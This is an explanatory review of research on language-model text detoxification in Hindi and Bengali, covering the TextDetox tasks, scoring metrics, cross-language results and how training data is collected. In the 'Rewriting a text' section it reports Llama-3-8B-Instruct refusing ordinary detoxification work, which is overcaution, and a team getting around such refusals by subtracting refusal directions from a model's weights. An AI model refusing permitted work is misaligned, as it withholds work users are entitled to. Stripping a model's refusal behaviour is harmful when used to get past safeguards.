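# Text detoxification with language models in Hindi and Bengali

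## What text detoxification is and how it is scored

Text detoxification is the rewriting of a toxic sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning. For example, "What a f**k is this about?" becomes "What is this about?" Researchers study it as an alternative to blocking abusive posts, which is the usual treatment. Most of them now use language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. These models detoxify English well, but researchers disagree about how much of that skill carries over to Hindi, Bengali and other languages with less data. They disagree partly because they differ on what counts as toxic, what counts as the same meaning, and how to combine the two in a single score.

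### The task

Detoxification is a form of text style transfer, in which a system changes the style of a text, such as its tone or sentiment, but keeps its content. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that much of the field now uses. The paper reports on TextDetox, a public competition in which research teams run their systems on the same sentences. Under its definition, a detoxification system is a function that takes a source style, a target style and a text, and returns a new text. A style classifier must give the new text the target label, here "non-toxic". The new text must also be fluent enough and close enough in content to the source to meet thresholds that each task can set for itself.

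The organisers used "toxic" in a narrow sense. They chose sentences with wording commonly called vulgar or profane, whether the overall message was neutral or toxic. They left out hateful messages that directly insult a person or group, because when the insult is the whole message, no neutral sentence means the same thing. For Hindi, they started with social media posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "profane", dropped the hate speech, and judged that only 1,007 of the remaining 2,328 posts could be detoxified.

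The boundary is less clear in the data than in the definition. The Hindi pair that illustrates the competition replaces an obscene noun with लोग ("people") in a sentence asking whether some group looks scared. An English pair from the annotators' interface replaces "arse hole" with "an unpleasant person" in a sentence telling a man called Greenman what he has proven to be. Both originals insult somebody directly. In the English pair, it is also debatable whether the rewrite keeps the meaning or only makes the insult milder.

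Some toxic words, like the one in the opening example, add no content, so a system can delete them. A toxic noun that refers to someone usually needs a substitute. For the 2025 PAN task, which expanded from nine languages to fifteen, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues told annotators to rephrase where possible and delete only as a last resort (*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, 2025).

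### Rewriting a text and detoxifying a model

"Detoxification" can also refer to model detoxification, which means training or steering a model so that its own output is less toxic. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) separates toxic-to-neutral rewriting from tests of toxic generation, in which researchers give a model the opening of a text and measure how toxic its continuation is. One such test set, RealToxicityPrompts, holds 100,000 openings from the English web. A model can do well on this kind of test by changing the subject or declining to continue, but a rewriting system has to keep the meaning of the original sentence.

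The two aims can conflict. When Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to detoxify sentences, they got refusals, typically citing sexual content, and their results table has no detoxification scores for that model. One team in TextDetox 2024 avoided this problem by using an "uncensored" version of the larger Llama 3, made by subtracting the directions in the model's weights associated with refusing. Safe behaviour in Hindi is therefore weak evidence that a model can rewrite toxic Hindi text, and may even be evidence that it can't.

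### Prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers use language models for detoxification in three ways. In zero-shot prompting, they describe the task and supply the toxic sentence, with no examples. In few-shot prompting, they add a few worked examples to the prompt. In fine-tuning, they change the model itself by training it further on examples of this one task. These examples are normally parallel data, meaning pairs of a toxic sentence and its neutral rewrite.

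Mukherjee and colleagues compared all three approaches. For both English and Hindi detoxification, they split 1,000 pairs into 400 for fine-tuning, 100 for development and 500 for testing. Their fine-tuning was parameter-efficient, meaning it trained only a small set of weights. TextDetox 2024 also received entries using each approach. One team prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with no examples, another put ten examples before each request, and a third fine-tuned mT0-XL, a multilingual model, on a mixture of parallel and translated data.

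These methods differ in how much detoxification data they need in Hindi or Bengali. Zero-shot prompting needs none. Fine-tuning in a language needs hundreds of pairs or more, which somebody has to write. Few-shot prompting needs only a few examples, and they can be in a different language from the test. One TextDetox team used English and Russian sentences that a model had already detoxified to build its prompts for the other languages, so a "few-shot result in Hindi" may involve no Hindi examples.

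### From three conditions to one number

The usual scores correspond to the three conditions in the definition. Style accuracy is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier labels non-toxic. For TextDetox 2024, Dementieva and colleagues trained one classifier for all nine languages, using 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts per language.

Content similarity measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the toxic original. A separate model, LaBSE, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Identical sentences score 1. Even an ideal rewrite usually scores below 1, because removing an insult changes the embedding a little.

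Fluency is the least consistently defined of the scores. Dan and colleagues describe a common approach in which a classifier judges whether each sentence is grammatically acceptable. TextDetox 2024 instead used ChrF1, which measures how many short character sequences the rewrite shares with a human-written one, because earlier work had found that scores of this type agree well with human ratings. Because ChrF1 measures closeness to one annotator's wording, a fluent rewrite in different words loses points.

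The joint score, J, multiplies the three values for each sentence and then averages over the test set. For n toxic sentences x and their rewrites y, with FL for the fluency term:

J = (1/n) × Σ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ)

J is the product of style accuracy (STA), content similarity (SIM) and fluency, each between 0 and 1. A rewrite that the classifier accepts as non-toxic (1), with a similarity of 0.8 and a fluency of 0.9, has a J of 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An unchanged copy of the toxic sentence scores 0 for style, 1 for similarity and, if the original was fluent, 1 for fluency. Its J is 0, but the arithmetic mean of its three scores is 0.67. A polite sentence about something else has about the same mean.

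| Output | Style | Similarity | Fluency | J | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rewrite | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Unchanged copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Polite but unrelated sentence | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

J multiplies the three scores for each sentence and then averages the products, which can give a different result from multiplying the average scores. Suppose a system copies one toxic input unchanged and replaces another with an unrelated clean sentence that has a similarity of 0. Its average style accuracy and average similarity are both 0.5, and its fluency is 1. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25, although the system detoxified neither input. J is 0 because each output scores 0 on either style accuracy or similarity.

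This problem arises in practice because Mukherjee and colleagues rank systems by an arithmetic mean. They describe it as the mean of style accuracy and content similarity, but the averages in their table also include BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. BLOOM-7B, prompted zero-shot in English, averaged 41.2 with a style accuracy of only 8.6 out of 100, which means the classifier still found more than nine in ten of its outputs toxic. OPT-6.7B had a style accuracy of 83.0 but a similarity of only 27.4, and averaged 37.0. Neither is a usable detoxifier, but BLOOM-7B ranks higher despite leaving the toxicity in place. According to the paper, similarity and BLEU both compare the output with the input. If so, an exact copy of the input would score 100 on each and average at least 66.7, while GPT-3.5, the strongest zero-shot system, averaged 66.4 on Hindi. The separate scores in the paper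 are therefore much more informative than the average.

A copy baseline returns its input unchanged, so it shows what score a system can get without detoxifying anything. In TextDetox 2024, its J was 0.061 in English and 0.035 in Hindi, close to the zero in the worked example. The scores are above zero because the classifier labels some toxic originals as non-toxic. It evidently mislabeled many in German and Arabic, where the baseline scored 0.287 and 0.294.

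Human ratings follow the same plan. For the final ranking in 2024, crowd workers judged 100 sentences per language. They said whether the original or the rewrite was more offensive, whether the two meant the same, and whether each was intelligible and correct. A rewrite passed on fluency if it rated no worse than its original, which is a much easier test than ChrF1. Mukherjee and colleagues also used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs of other systems. It scored samples of 50 outputs from one to five on style, content and fluency. In 2025, TextDetox added a leaderboard from LLM judges and revised its automatic metrics, so J scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

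### Hindi and Bengali

Around 600 million people speak Hindi, including second-language speakers, and more than 250 million speak Bengali, most of them in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The two languages are related, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Bengali in its own script. Online, many people type either language in Latin letters. Hindi speakers also freely mix in English, and the mixture is called Hinglish.

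How well language models recognise abuse in Hindi and Bengali has begun to matter in practice in South Asia this year. By mid-2026, language models had replaced half of the human review requests at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the company aimed to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Indian law also pushes platforms towards automation. Since February, they have had three hours instead of 36 to remove content that an authority deems unlawful, and the largest must use automated tools to find identical copies. Meta's restrictions in India then rose more than 130-fold in the first half of the year, as Reuters reported in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (2026). Meta (2026) says that its newer systems work in the languages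 of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang. But in August, Indian officials asked the company for more human moderation and a better grasp of Indian languages, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks* (2026). In Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026), one official described how a government department's post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives had disappeared because of that single term. Meta has also let abuse through. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* cites a 2024 test in which the company approved 14 of 22 hateful advertisements in Hindi, Bengali and three other languages. Many of the removals in these reports concern politics and legal orders rather than profanity, and none of the reports describes rewriting, but a rewriting system also needs to recognise how a word is used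 in its sentence, which the officials found lacking in Meta's moderation.

Researchers call both Hindi and Bengali "low-resource", a label that refers to the data available for a task and has little to do with the number of speakers. Hindi has far more digital text than most of the world's languages, but little material for detoxification. In TextDetox 2024, the teams had 11,939 English pairs to train on and no Hindi training set. Two annotators wrote 1,000 Hindi pairs by hand, which the organisers divided into 400 for development and 600 for testing. The competition's list of toxic keywords, which one baseline system deletes wherever they occur, was also much shorter for Hindi, with 133 entries compared with 3,390 for English. In 2025, the organisers released the 400 Hindi development pairs as training data, about a thirtieth of the English figure.

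Neither edition of TextDetox includes Bengali, and neither does any of the rewriting datasets that Dan and colleagues list. Mukherjee and colleagues did test Bengali, but only on sentiment transfer, which turns a negative sentence into a positive one or the reverse. They attribute the weak Bengali results to a scarcity of good training data, but their experiment did not isolate that cause. Sentiment transfer is also an awkward substitute for detoxification because it reverses what a sentence claims. In one of their examples, a complaint that Matt was neither cool nor helpful has to become praise of Matt. A detoxifier has to keep the complaint and remove only the abuse.

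## The case that gains shrink outside English

Mukherjee and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in 2024 and concluded that some prompted language models did well in English but only moderately in Hindi and Bengali. They argued that good results in a language need dedicated data and specialised models. Newer models have since replaced all those they tested, but no one appears to have repeated the full experiment with current models.

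Mukherjee and colleagues describe their subject in the abstract as "sentiment transfer and text detoxification across three languages: English, Hindi, and Bengali", but do not mention there that their Bengali results cover only sentiment transfer. The study therefore contains no evidence on how well any model detoxifies Bengali.

### What the study tested

Mukherjee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and 27 open models with 560 million to 30 billion parameters. They left out GPT-4 because they wanted to use it as a judge, and language models tend to favour their own outputs. The three sentiment datasets and two detoxification datasets each had 400 pairs for training and 500 for testing.

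The team didn't test every model in all three setups. They prompted GPT-3.5 with and without examples but didn't fine-tune it. They fine-tuned only "base" models, which have had no extra training in following instructions, and none larger than 13 billion parameters. Their published few-shot prompt for English detoxification has four toxic sentences with their rewrites. Because of the cost, they kept the default fine-tuning settings, except that they raised the number of passes through the training data from three to five. For comparison, they included older, smaller systems of their own. The better of the two for detoxification, KT ("knowledge transfer"), first learned to turn negative reviews into positive ones and then to detoxify.

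The detoxification data came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Text Detoxification as Style Transfer in English and Hindi* (Mukherjee, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). They started from an English collection with 1,108 distinct toxic sentences, chose one rewrite for each, and translated 500 random pairs into Hindi by hand. The Hindi sentences have the same content as English ones, which helps when comparing the languages. But they are translations of what English speakers write online, including complaints about "the dems" and climate change. Translation also removed some of the contrast between toxic and neutral. For instance, "awful" and "god awful" come out about equally strong in Hindi.

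The Hindi training pairs have a bigger problem. In that earlier work, the group produced them by machine translation and noticed that some translations were less toxic than the English, or not toxic at all. The 2024 study probably reused these pairs, since the group had translated only 500 of its 1,000 Hindi pairs by hand. If so, its fine-tuned Hindi models were trained on worse data than its English ones.

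### Detoxification in English and Hindi

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had a style accuracy of 99.2 in English and 80.2 in Hindi. With 500 test sentences, chance could move the Hindi figure by about 3.5 points either way, which is too little to explain the 19-point gap. Other models that could follow the English instruction dropped by a similar amount: Mistral-7B-Instruct from 89.4 to 61.8, Zephyr-7B from 96.8 to 71.8, and Llama-2-Chat-7B from 82.8 to 61.8.

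However, GPT-3.5 scores almost as high in Hindi (66.4) as in English (67.7) on the average that Mukherjee and colleagues use to rank systems. The table gives the published scores for four systems, and the last column is calculated from them.

| System | Language | Style accuracy | Content similarity | BLEU | Mean of all three | Mean of style and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | English | 99.2 | 73.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 86.6 |
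| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Hindi | 80.2 | 79.3 | 39.7 | 66.4 | 79.8 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | English | 96.6 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 70.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | Hindi | 80.0 | 80.2 | 39.7 | 66.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | English | 95.6 | 76.1 | 42.8 | 71.5 | 85.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | Hindi | 73.8 | 75.5 | 36.3 | 61.9 | 74.7 |
| KT (older system) | English | 92.0 | 77.5 | 45.6 | 71.7 | 84.8 |
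| KT (older system) | Hindi | 76.6 | 78.6 | 42.0 | 65.7 | 77.6 |

The two comparisons differ because similarity and BLEU move in the opposite direction from style accuracy. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 scores 19.0 points lower in Hindi than in English on style accuracy, but 5.4 points higher on similarity and 9.6 points higher on BLEU. The net loss is 4.0 points, which lowers the average of the three scores by 1.3 points.

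The likely reason is that GPT-3.5 edited Hindi less. In one of the published samples, it turned an English demand to "shut the hell up" into "Please refrain from speaking until you have a clear understanding of the topic," but it returned the Hindi version of the same sentence word for word. The English output removes all the rudeness but shares few words with the original. An average that counts overlap twice and style once can give it about the same score as the unchanged Hindi sentence, which is still rude.

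The gap also depends on whether the average includes BLEU, as it does in the results table but not in the paper's definition. Without BLEU, GPT-3.5 would score 86.6 in English and 79.8 in Hindi, a gap of 6.8 points. The same outputs therefore give a gap of 19, 6.8 or 1.3 points, depending on the measure. Style accuracy comes closest to measuring whether the model removed the toxicity, but it doesn't measure whether the meaning survived.

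The overlap scores also don't fit the paper's description of similarity and BLEU as comparing each output with the toxic input. Mistral-7B-Instruct has a Hindi BLEU of only 30.8, though its two published zero-shot samples in Hindi are near-copies of the input. The three sizes of the original Llama, prompted zero-shot in Hindi, all have a similarity just under 80 and a BLEU just over 42. These scores would make sense if the models mostly repeated the input and the researchers compared the outputs with the human rewrites.

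If that is what happened, a system that does nothing would average about 58 in Hindi and a little over 40 in English, rather than the 66.7 or more that follows from the paper's description. GPT-3.5 would then score about 25 points higher than doing nothing in English, but only about 8 points higher in Hindi. This would be much stronger evidence that gains shrink than the published averages are. Part of the difference would still come from the Hindi toxicity classifier, which is right only 70.9% of the time and accepts about half of the sentences that weak models leave toxic.

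### What examples and fine-tuning added

Adding examples to the prompt changed how GPT-3.5 edited English but did little to improve its results in Hindi. In English, its style accuracy fell slightly, from 99.2 to 96.6, while its BLEU rose from 30.1 to 38.6, so it seems to have made lighter edits, closer to those in the examples. In Hindi, its style accuracy went from 80.2 to 80.0 and its average from 66.4 to 66.6.

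Fine-tuning had a large effect on the open models in English and a much smaller one in Hindi:

- Llama-7B went from an average of 40.6 to 70.1 in English, but only from 58.2 to 59.2 in Hindi. Its style accuracy rose from 11.6 to 91.8 in English and from 52.6 to 67.4 in Hindi, where it lost similarity as it began to edit more.
- BLOOM-7B rose from 41.2 to 70.0 in English and from 57.0 to 64.1 in Hindi.
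- Falcon-7B improved from 53.3 to 66.4 in English and slipped from 51.1 to 50.5 in Hindi.

The same number of training pairs improved results much less in Hindi than in English. But if the Hindi pairs were machine translations with some of the toxicity missing, the experiment changed both the language and the quality of the data, so it doesn't show how much 400 good Hindi pairs would have helped. The models also differed in how much Hindi they had seen before, which may be why fine-tuned OPT-6.7B reached a style accuracy of 95.8 in English and only 58.2 in Hindi.

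The best fine-tuned model, Llama-3-8B, averaged 73.0 in English and 66.1 in Hindi. It beat few-shot GPT-3.5 by 2.2 points in English but trailed it by half a point in Hindi, where it was only 0.4 points ahead of KT. Mukherjee and colleagues take the improvement from fine-tuning as evidence that dedicated datasets are necessary. This is a fair reading for the open models but less convincing for GPT-3.5, which had the highest Hindi average in the study without fine-tuning. However, the differences in Hindi are too small to establish a winner.

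Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused to detoxify text, so it has no scores on that task. It did attempt sentiment transfer, with zero-shot style accuracies of 92.2 in English, 71.6 in Hindi and 50.1 in Bengali, so it could follow a rewriting instruction. The refusals are an obstacle for anyone who wants to use such a model, but they provide little evidence about the gap between languages, since the English scores are missing too.

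### Sentiment transfer in three languages

For sentiment transfer, the study has results in all three languages. GPT-3.5 did worse in Hindi than in English, and worse again in Bengali.

| GPT-3.5 on sentiment transfer | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style accuracy, zero-shot | 93.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| Style accuracy, few-shot | 95.1 | 90.2 | 84.2 |
| Average of three scores, zero-shot | 72.9 | 69.8 | 64.5 |
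| Average of three scores, few-shot | 73.7 | 71.3 | 65.7 |

Examples helped more in the two Indian languages than in English. They cut the gap in style accuracy with English from 10.0 points to 4.9 for Hindi and from 13.5 to 10.9 for Bengali. Fine-tuning helped some open models even more. Llama-3-8B's style accuracy in Bengali rose from 58.4 with zero-shot prompting to 81.9 after fine-tuning, slightly above zero-shot GPT-3.5.

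The loss in Bengali looks larger in the average than in the other scores. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 had nearly the same content similarity in Bengali (81.7) as in English (81.4), but its BLEU was 12.1 points lower in Bengali, which accounts for almost half of the difference between the two averages. BLEU falls when the wording differs, even if the meaning is preserved.

The Hindi results are another reason to think that Bengali sentiment scores are a poor guide to how well a model can detoxify Bengali text. With a few examples, GPT-3.5 gained 6.8 points of style accuracy on Hindi sentiment but lost 0.2 on Hindi detoxification.

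### What GPT-4 and human raters found

Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the detoxified sentences. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 averaged 4.26 out of five for style in English and 3.46 in Hindi, and 4.38 for content in both languages. Mistral-7B-Instruct's style score fell further, from 3.08 in English to 1.52 in Hindi. Like the toxicity classifier's results, these ratings indicate that the models left more toxicity in the Hindi sentences.

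The paper concludes that fine-tuned models and the older systems did better than prompted models, but GPT-4's ratings give this less support. In Hindi, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had a style rating of 3.22 and KT had 2.30. Both did better than Mistral but worse than zero-shot GPT-3.5. The team also chose the open models for this round by their performance in English, so a model that was unusually good at Hindi could have been left out.

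Human raters judged only sentiment transfer, in English and Hindi. They gave zero-shot GPT-3.5 a style rating of 4.66 in English and 4.18 in Hindi. With examples in the prompt, the ratings were 4.66 and 4.72. The 0.06 difference is negligible on 50 outputs, so raters found no loss in Hindi for the strongest model in its best setup. But few-shot Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 4.30 in English to 2.26 in Hindi. At least for sentiment transfer, the loss in Hindi varied by model, and adding a few examples removed it for GPT-3.5.

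The 2024 study has no human ratings of detoxification in any language, and no human ratings of Bengali at all. In the earlier dataset paper, Mukherjee and colleagues asked language experts to rate 50 detoxified outputs per language from each of four small systems. Average style ratings ranged from 2.6 to 3.3 in English but only from 1.9 to 2.0 in Hindi, while content ratings were 4.7 or above in both. The raters therefore found a gap between English and Hindi in detoxification itself, but the systems predate the large models, and three of them were trained on machine-translated Hindi.

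KT was among those systems, and its automatic scores are a reason to be cautious about the others' scores. Its style accuracy was 71.0 in English and 92.0 in Hindi in the dataset paper, but 92.0 in English and 76.6 in Hindi in the 2024 study, which used a different classifier. Its similarity and BLEU scores are identical in the two papers, so the outputs were probably the same. The experts' ratings were higher in English (3.0) than in Hindi (1.9), which matches the pattern in the 2024 study.

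Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, used further human ratings of Hindi detoxification and Bengali sentiment transfer to check how well automatic scores agree with people. They tested outputs from the same generation of models and published correlations but not the average ratings, which would show whether people saw a gap. On detoxification, GPT-4's style ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings, at 0.74 in both English and Hindi. On fluency, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.17.

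GPT-4's fluency ratings for few-shot GPT-3.5, 3.88 in English and 2.94 in Hindi, therefore provide almost no evidence of a gap. Its style ratings are better evidence but not conclusive, because GPT-4 could mark every Hindi sentence one point too low and still have the same correlation of 0.74.

### A newer test in Hindi

*Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, May 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with newer models, though it used different data. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-mini in 15 languages, using 600 test sentences per language from the TextDetox competition, and scored the outputs with J. They had no Bengali data.

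Given only an instruction to detoxify the sentence, GPT-4.1-mini had a J score of 0.52 in English, 0.25 in Hindi and 0.08 in Hinglish. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.37 in English and 0.01 in Hindi. Taken at face value, the GPT-3.5 result means the model could barely detoxify Hindi, which is hard to reconcile with the style accuracy of 80.2 in the 2024 study.

The prompt is a likelier explanation. El Attar and colleagues machine-translated the instruction into the language of each test sentence, and GPT-3.5 may have failed to interpret it correctly. In Ukrainian, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.51 when it was given a list of the toxic words in the sentence and told to remove them. In Hindi, the same change raised the score from 0.01 to 0.23. A model with no ability in the language couldn't have improved that much. The new prompt also included an explicit instruction to keep the meaning, so the word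 list may not account for all of the improvement.

GPT-4.1-mini is the more informative case because it evidently followed the shorter instruction. Listing the toxic words raised its J score only from 0.25 to 0.28 in Hindi and from 0.52 to 0.53 in English, so its Hindi score remained about half its English one. This is the best evidence that the gap persisted after GPT-3.5, although GPT-4.1-mini is small and no longer recent. El Attar and colleagues had no human ratings, and they found sensible English rewrites with J scores close to zero. The lower Hindi score therefore doesn't mean that people would find the Hindi rewrites half as good.

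Their results also suggest that skill declines in Hindi, but not in every language other than English. With the shorter instruction, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.55 in French and Italian and 0.54 in Ukrainian, all slightly above its English score. It scored 0.35 in German and 0.11 in Chinese. J scores aren't strictly comparable between languages, since the reference rewrites and the classifier's errors differ.

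### The missing Bengali test

The comparison at the centre of the debate is still missing for Bengali. Mohsin, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) say in *BANGLANIRTOX* that no earlier work had addressed Bengali detoxification. They collected 68,041 toxic Bengali texts from existing datasets to build a corpus with labels, short explanations and neutral rewrites by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose Gemini after comparing its outputs on a sample with those of GPT-4o and Grok-3, but their results table has no detoxification scores for any of the three.

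The systems they did score are smaller. The best model they fine-tuned on the corpus, BanglaLlama, had a J of 0.22. Prompted without examples, mBART (an older multilingual model) and TigerLLM (a model built for Bengali) each had 0.14. All three scored below the copy baseline of 0.32. The only system that beat the baseline was an mBART model trained on English detoxification pairs that the team had translated with Google Translate, which had a J of 0.35.

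These results are not enough to conclude that Bengali models do worse than leaving the text unchanged. The baseline's other scores were 0.37 for style, 1.00 for similarity and 0.50 for fluency. Under the usual formula, these would give a J of about 0.19, so Mohsin and colleagues must have calculated either J or one of its parts differently. Even 0.19 is high for a system that does nothing, which suggests that the toxicity classifier judged many sentences in the supposedly toxic test set to be non-toxic. Humans also didn't check all of the rewrites in the corpus, and Gemini sometimes returned nothing for the most toxic inputs, which leaves gaps where detoxification matters most.

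Mohsin and colleagues also didn't test their models in English, so their scores can't be used to tell whether models detoxify Bengali less well than English. Testing this would require matched toxic sentences in English and Bengali, the same prompted models on both, and Bengali speakers to rate the results. The 2024 study met the first two requirements for Hindi but none for Bengali detoxification.

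## The case for training data in each language

The 2024 comparison of prompting and fine-tuning ended with a call for dedicated data in each language. That view predates the large models in the comparison, and the first evidence for it came from English and Russian.

### Early attempts to do without it

*Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* (Moskovskiy, Dementieva and Panchenko, 2022) reports little cross-lingual transfer, meaning improvement in one language from training in another. The team fine-tuned two multilingual models, mT5 and mBART, on detoxification pairs in English or Russian and tested them on the other language. An mBART model trained on English pairs had a J of 0.62 in English but 0.20 in Russian, where a system that only deleted listed words scored 0.36. Trained on Russian pairs, mBART scored 0.48 in Russian and 0.30 in English.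 The team concluded that fine-tuning in each language was inevitable.

They also reported that the models had returned the toxic sentences almost unchanged, but the scores do not fit that description. The English-trained mBART had a style accuracy of 92% in Russian and a content similarity of only 0.40, whereas near-copies would have low style accuracy and high content similarity. Apparently, most of the outputs were non-toxic but no longer meant the same thing. Fine-tuning on English had probably changed the model's weights in a way that damaged its ability to write Russian. Prompting does not change the weights, so the failure is weaker evidence about prompted models than the conclusion suggests.

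A year later, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, compared four ways to detoxify a language that has no parallel data:

- Backtranslation: translate the toxic sentence into English, detoxify it there and translate the result back.
- Translated training data: translate the English pairs once and fine-tune a model on them.
- Multitask learning: fine-tune on the English pairs and their translations together, and add translation and paraphrasing exercises.
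- An adapter: insert a small extra layer between the part of the model that reads and the part that writes, and train only that layer on English pairs. The rest of the model keeps what it knows about other languages.

None of the four methods matched a model trained on Russian pairs, which had a J of 0.45 in Russian. Backtranslation scored 0.35, multitask learning 0.32, the adapter 0.30 and translated training data 0.26. Three annotators then judged 50 outputs from each of the best systems. They rated the adapter at 0.72 and backtranslation at only 0.40, because backtranslation had lost the meaning of nearly half the sentences. The model trained on Russian pairs scored 0.82, but its lead over the adapter is too small to be sure of with 50 sentences. In the other direction, from Russian to English, the model trained on English pairs had a much larger lead, scoring 0.90 against 0.58 for backtranslation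 and 0.42 for the adapter.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models were small and could not be prompted to detoxify a sentence, but one finding from 2023 still matters for Hindi and Bengali. In Russian, the model trained on translated pairs had a style accuracy of 43%, compared with 74% for the model trained on Russian pairs. Dementieva and colleagues suspected that the translation system had dropped some of the toxic wording, so the model saw fewer examples of what to remove. Mukherjee and colleagues had the same problem when they translated their training pairs into Hindi.

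### How researchers collect pairs

The alternative is to pay people to write the pairs. Most collections follow a procedure from ParaDetox, an English dataset of 2022, which splits the work into three small tasks for crowd workers:

1. Rewrite the toxic sentence politely, or skip it if no polite version would keep the meaning.
2. Compare the original with the rewrite and say whether they mean the same.
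3. Read the rewrite and say whether it is still offensive.

The second and third tasks check the first, so a research team doesn't have to read every pair. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024) used the procedure for Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. They machine-translated the instructions, had native speakers correct them, and tested each worker's command of the language. Native speakers then reviewed 100 pairs in each language and rejected fewer than 10%.

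The team paid crowd workers $849 for 4,661 Ukrainian rewrites and $278 for 565 Spanish ones, or about 18 and 49 cents each. At the Spanish price, 400 pairs would cost about $200. That excludes researchers' time, and crowdsourcing platforms don't support every language, but the price of the rewrites can't explain why Hindi and Bengali have so little data.

### The two Hindi collections

For Hindi, the organisers of TextDetox 2024 used two annotators instead of crowd workers. They took 1,455 "profane" and 873 "offensive" posts from HASOC, a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech. According to Dementieva and colleagues, one researcher dropped posts of fewer than five words, shortened those of more than 25 without changing their meaning or toxicity, and decided which posts could be detoxified, leaving 1,007 of the 2,328. The team then detoxified 24 of these, had two native speakers check the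 results, and gave them to the annotators as examples for the rest.

Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) report in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* that each post went to only one annotator, and that a language lead and subject experts then checked the pairs. The Hindi set therefore had expert review instead of separate votes on meaning and toxicity, and it has one rewrite per sentence.

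The share of posts that nobody could rewrite depends heavily on where the posts come from. More than half of the Hindi posts were dropped, compared with 20% of the Ukrainian sentences in *MultiParaDetox*. The Ukrainian team searched tweets for obscene words, which a writer can often delete or replace. The Hindi posts, which come from HASOC, include many that offend without swearing. A Hindi detoxifier on a real platform would have to handle such posts too, but the test set has none of them.

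Dementieva and colleagues also used GPT-4 to classify the edits in the pairs. In Hindi, 47% were deletions and 44% were rephrasings, compared with 27% and 60% in English. A model trained on English pairs would learn to delete less often than the Hindi annotators did. But two people wrote all the Hindi rewrites, so the difference may reflect their habits as much as the language.

The second Hindi collection consists of 500 pairs that Mukherjee and colleagues translated from English by hand. Hindi has several words for "you", and wherever possible the translators used the familiar तू (*tu*) in the toxic sentence and the polite आप (*aap*) in the neutral one. A model can't learn this distinction from English pairs, and a sentence that keeps तू can still sound rude to a stranger even after the model removes every swear word.

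Translation also causes errors that wouldn't occur in sentences written by Hindi speakers. "You are a veritable idiot!" became "तू एक सत्यनिष्ठ बेवकूफ है!" The word used for "veritable", सत्यनिष्ठ, means "honest" or "upright". One of the study's systems removed "idiot", switched to the polite pronoun and produced "You are an honest person", which is clean but turns the insult into a compliment.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that their Hindi results may have been inconsistent because their training pairs were machine-translated. This is plausible, but they had no native training pairs for comparison.

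### Native pairs against translated pairs

Two studies have made that comparison directly. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned mBART either on English pairs translated into the target language or on pairs written by native speakers. The nine-language study that introduced the TextDetox Hindi set to a wider audience did the same with 400 pairs per language. The table shows both sets of results, and the rows with 400 sentences come from the nine-language study. The studies measured fluency differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

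| Test language | Toxic sentences with native rewrites | J with translated pairs | J with native pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 8,500 | 0.333 | 0.492 |
| Ukrainian | 2,122 | 0.309 | 0.511 |
| Spanish | 337 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| Russian | 400 | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Ukrainian | 400 | 0.343 | 0.345 |
| Spanish | 400 | 0.315 | 0.289 |
| Hindi | 400 | 0.142 | 0.171 |

Native data made a large difference in Russian and Ukrainian when there were thousands of sentences. With 400, the advantage disappeared in Ukrainian and reversed in Russian. The amount of data is the most obvious explanation, although the studies differ in other ways, including how the outputs were scored. If this explanation is right, each language needs thousands of training pairs, while Hindi has 400.

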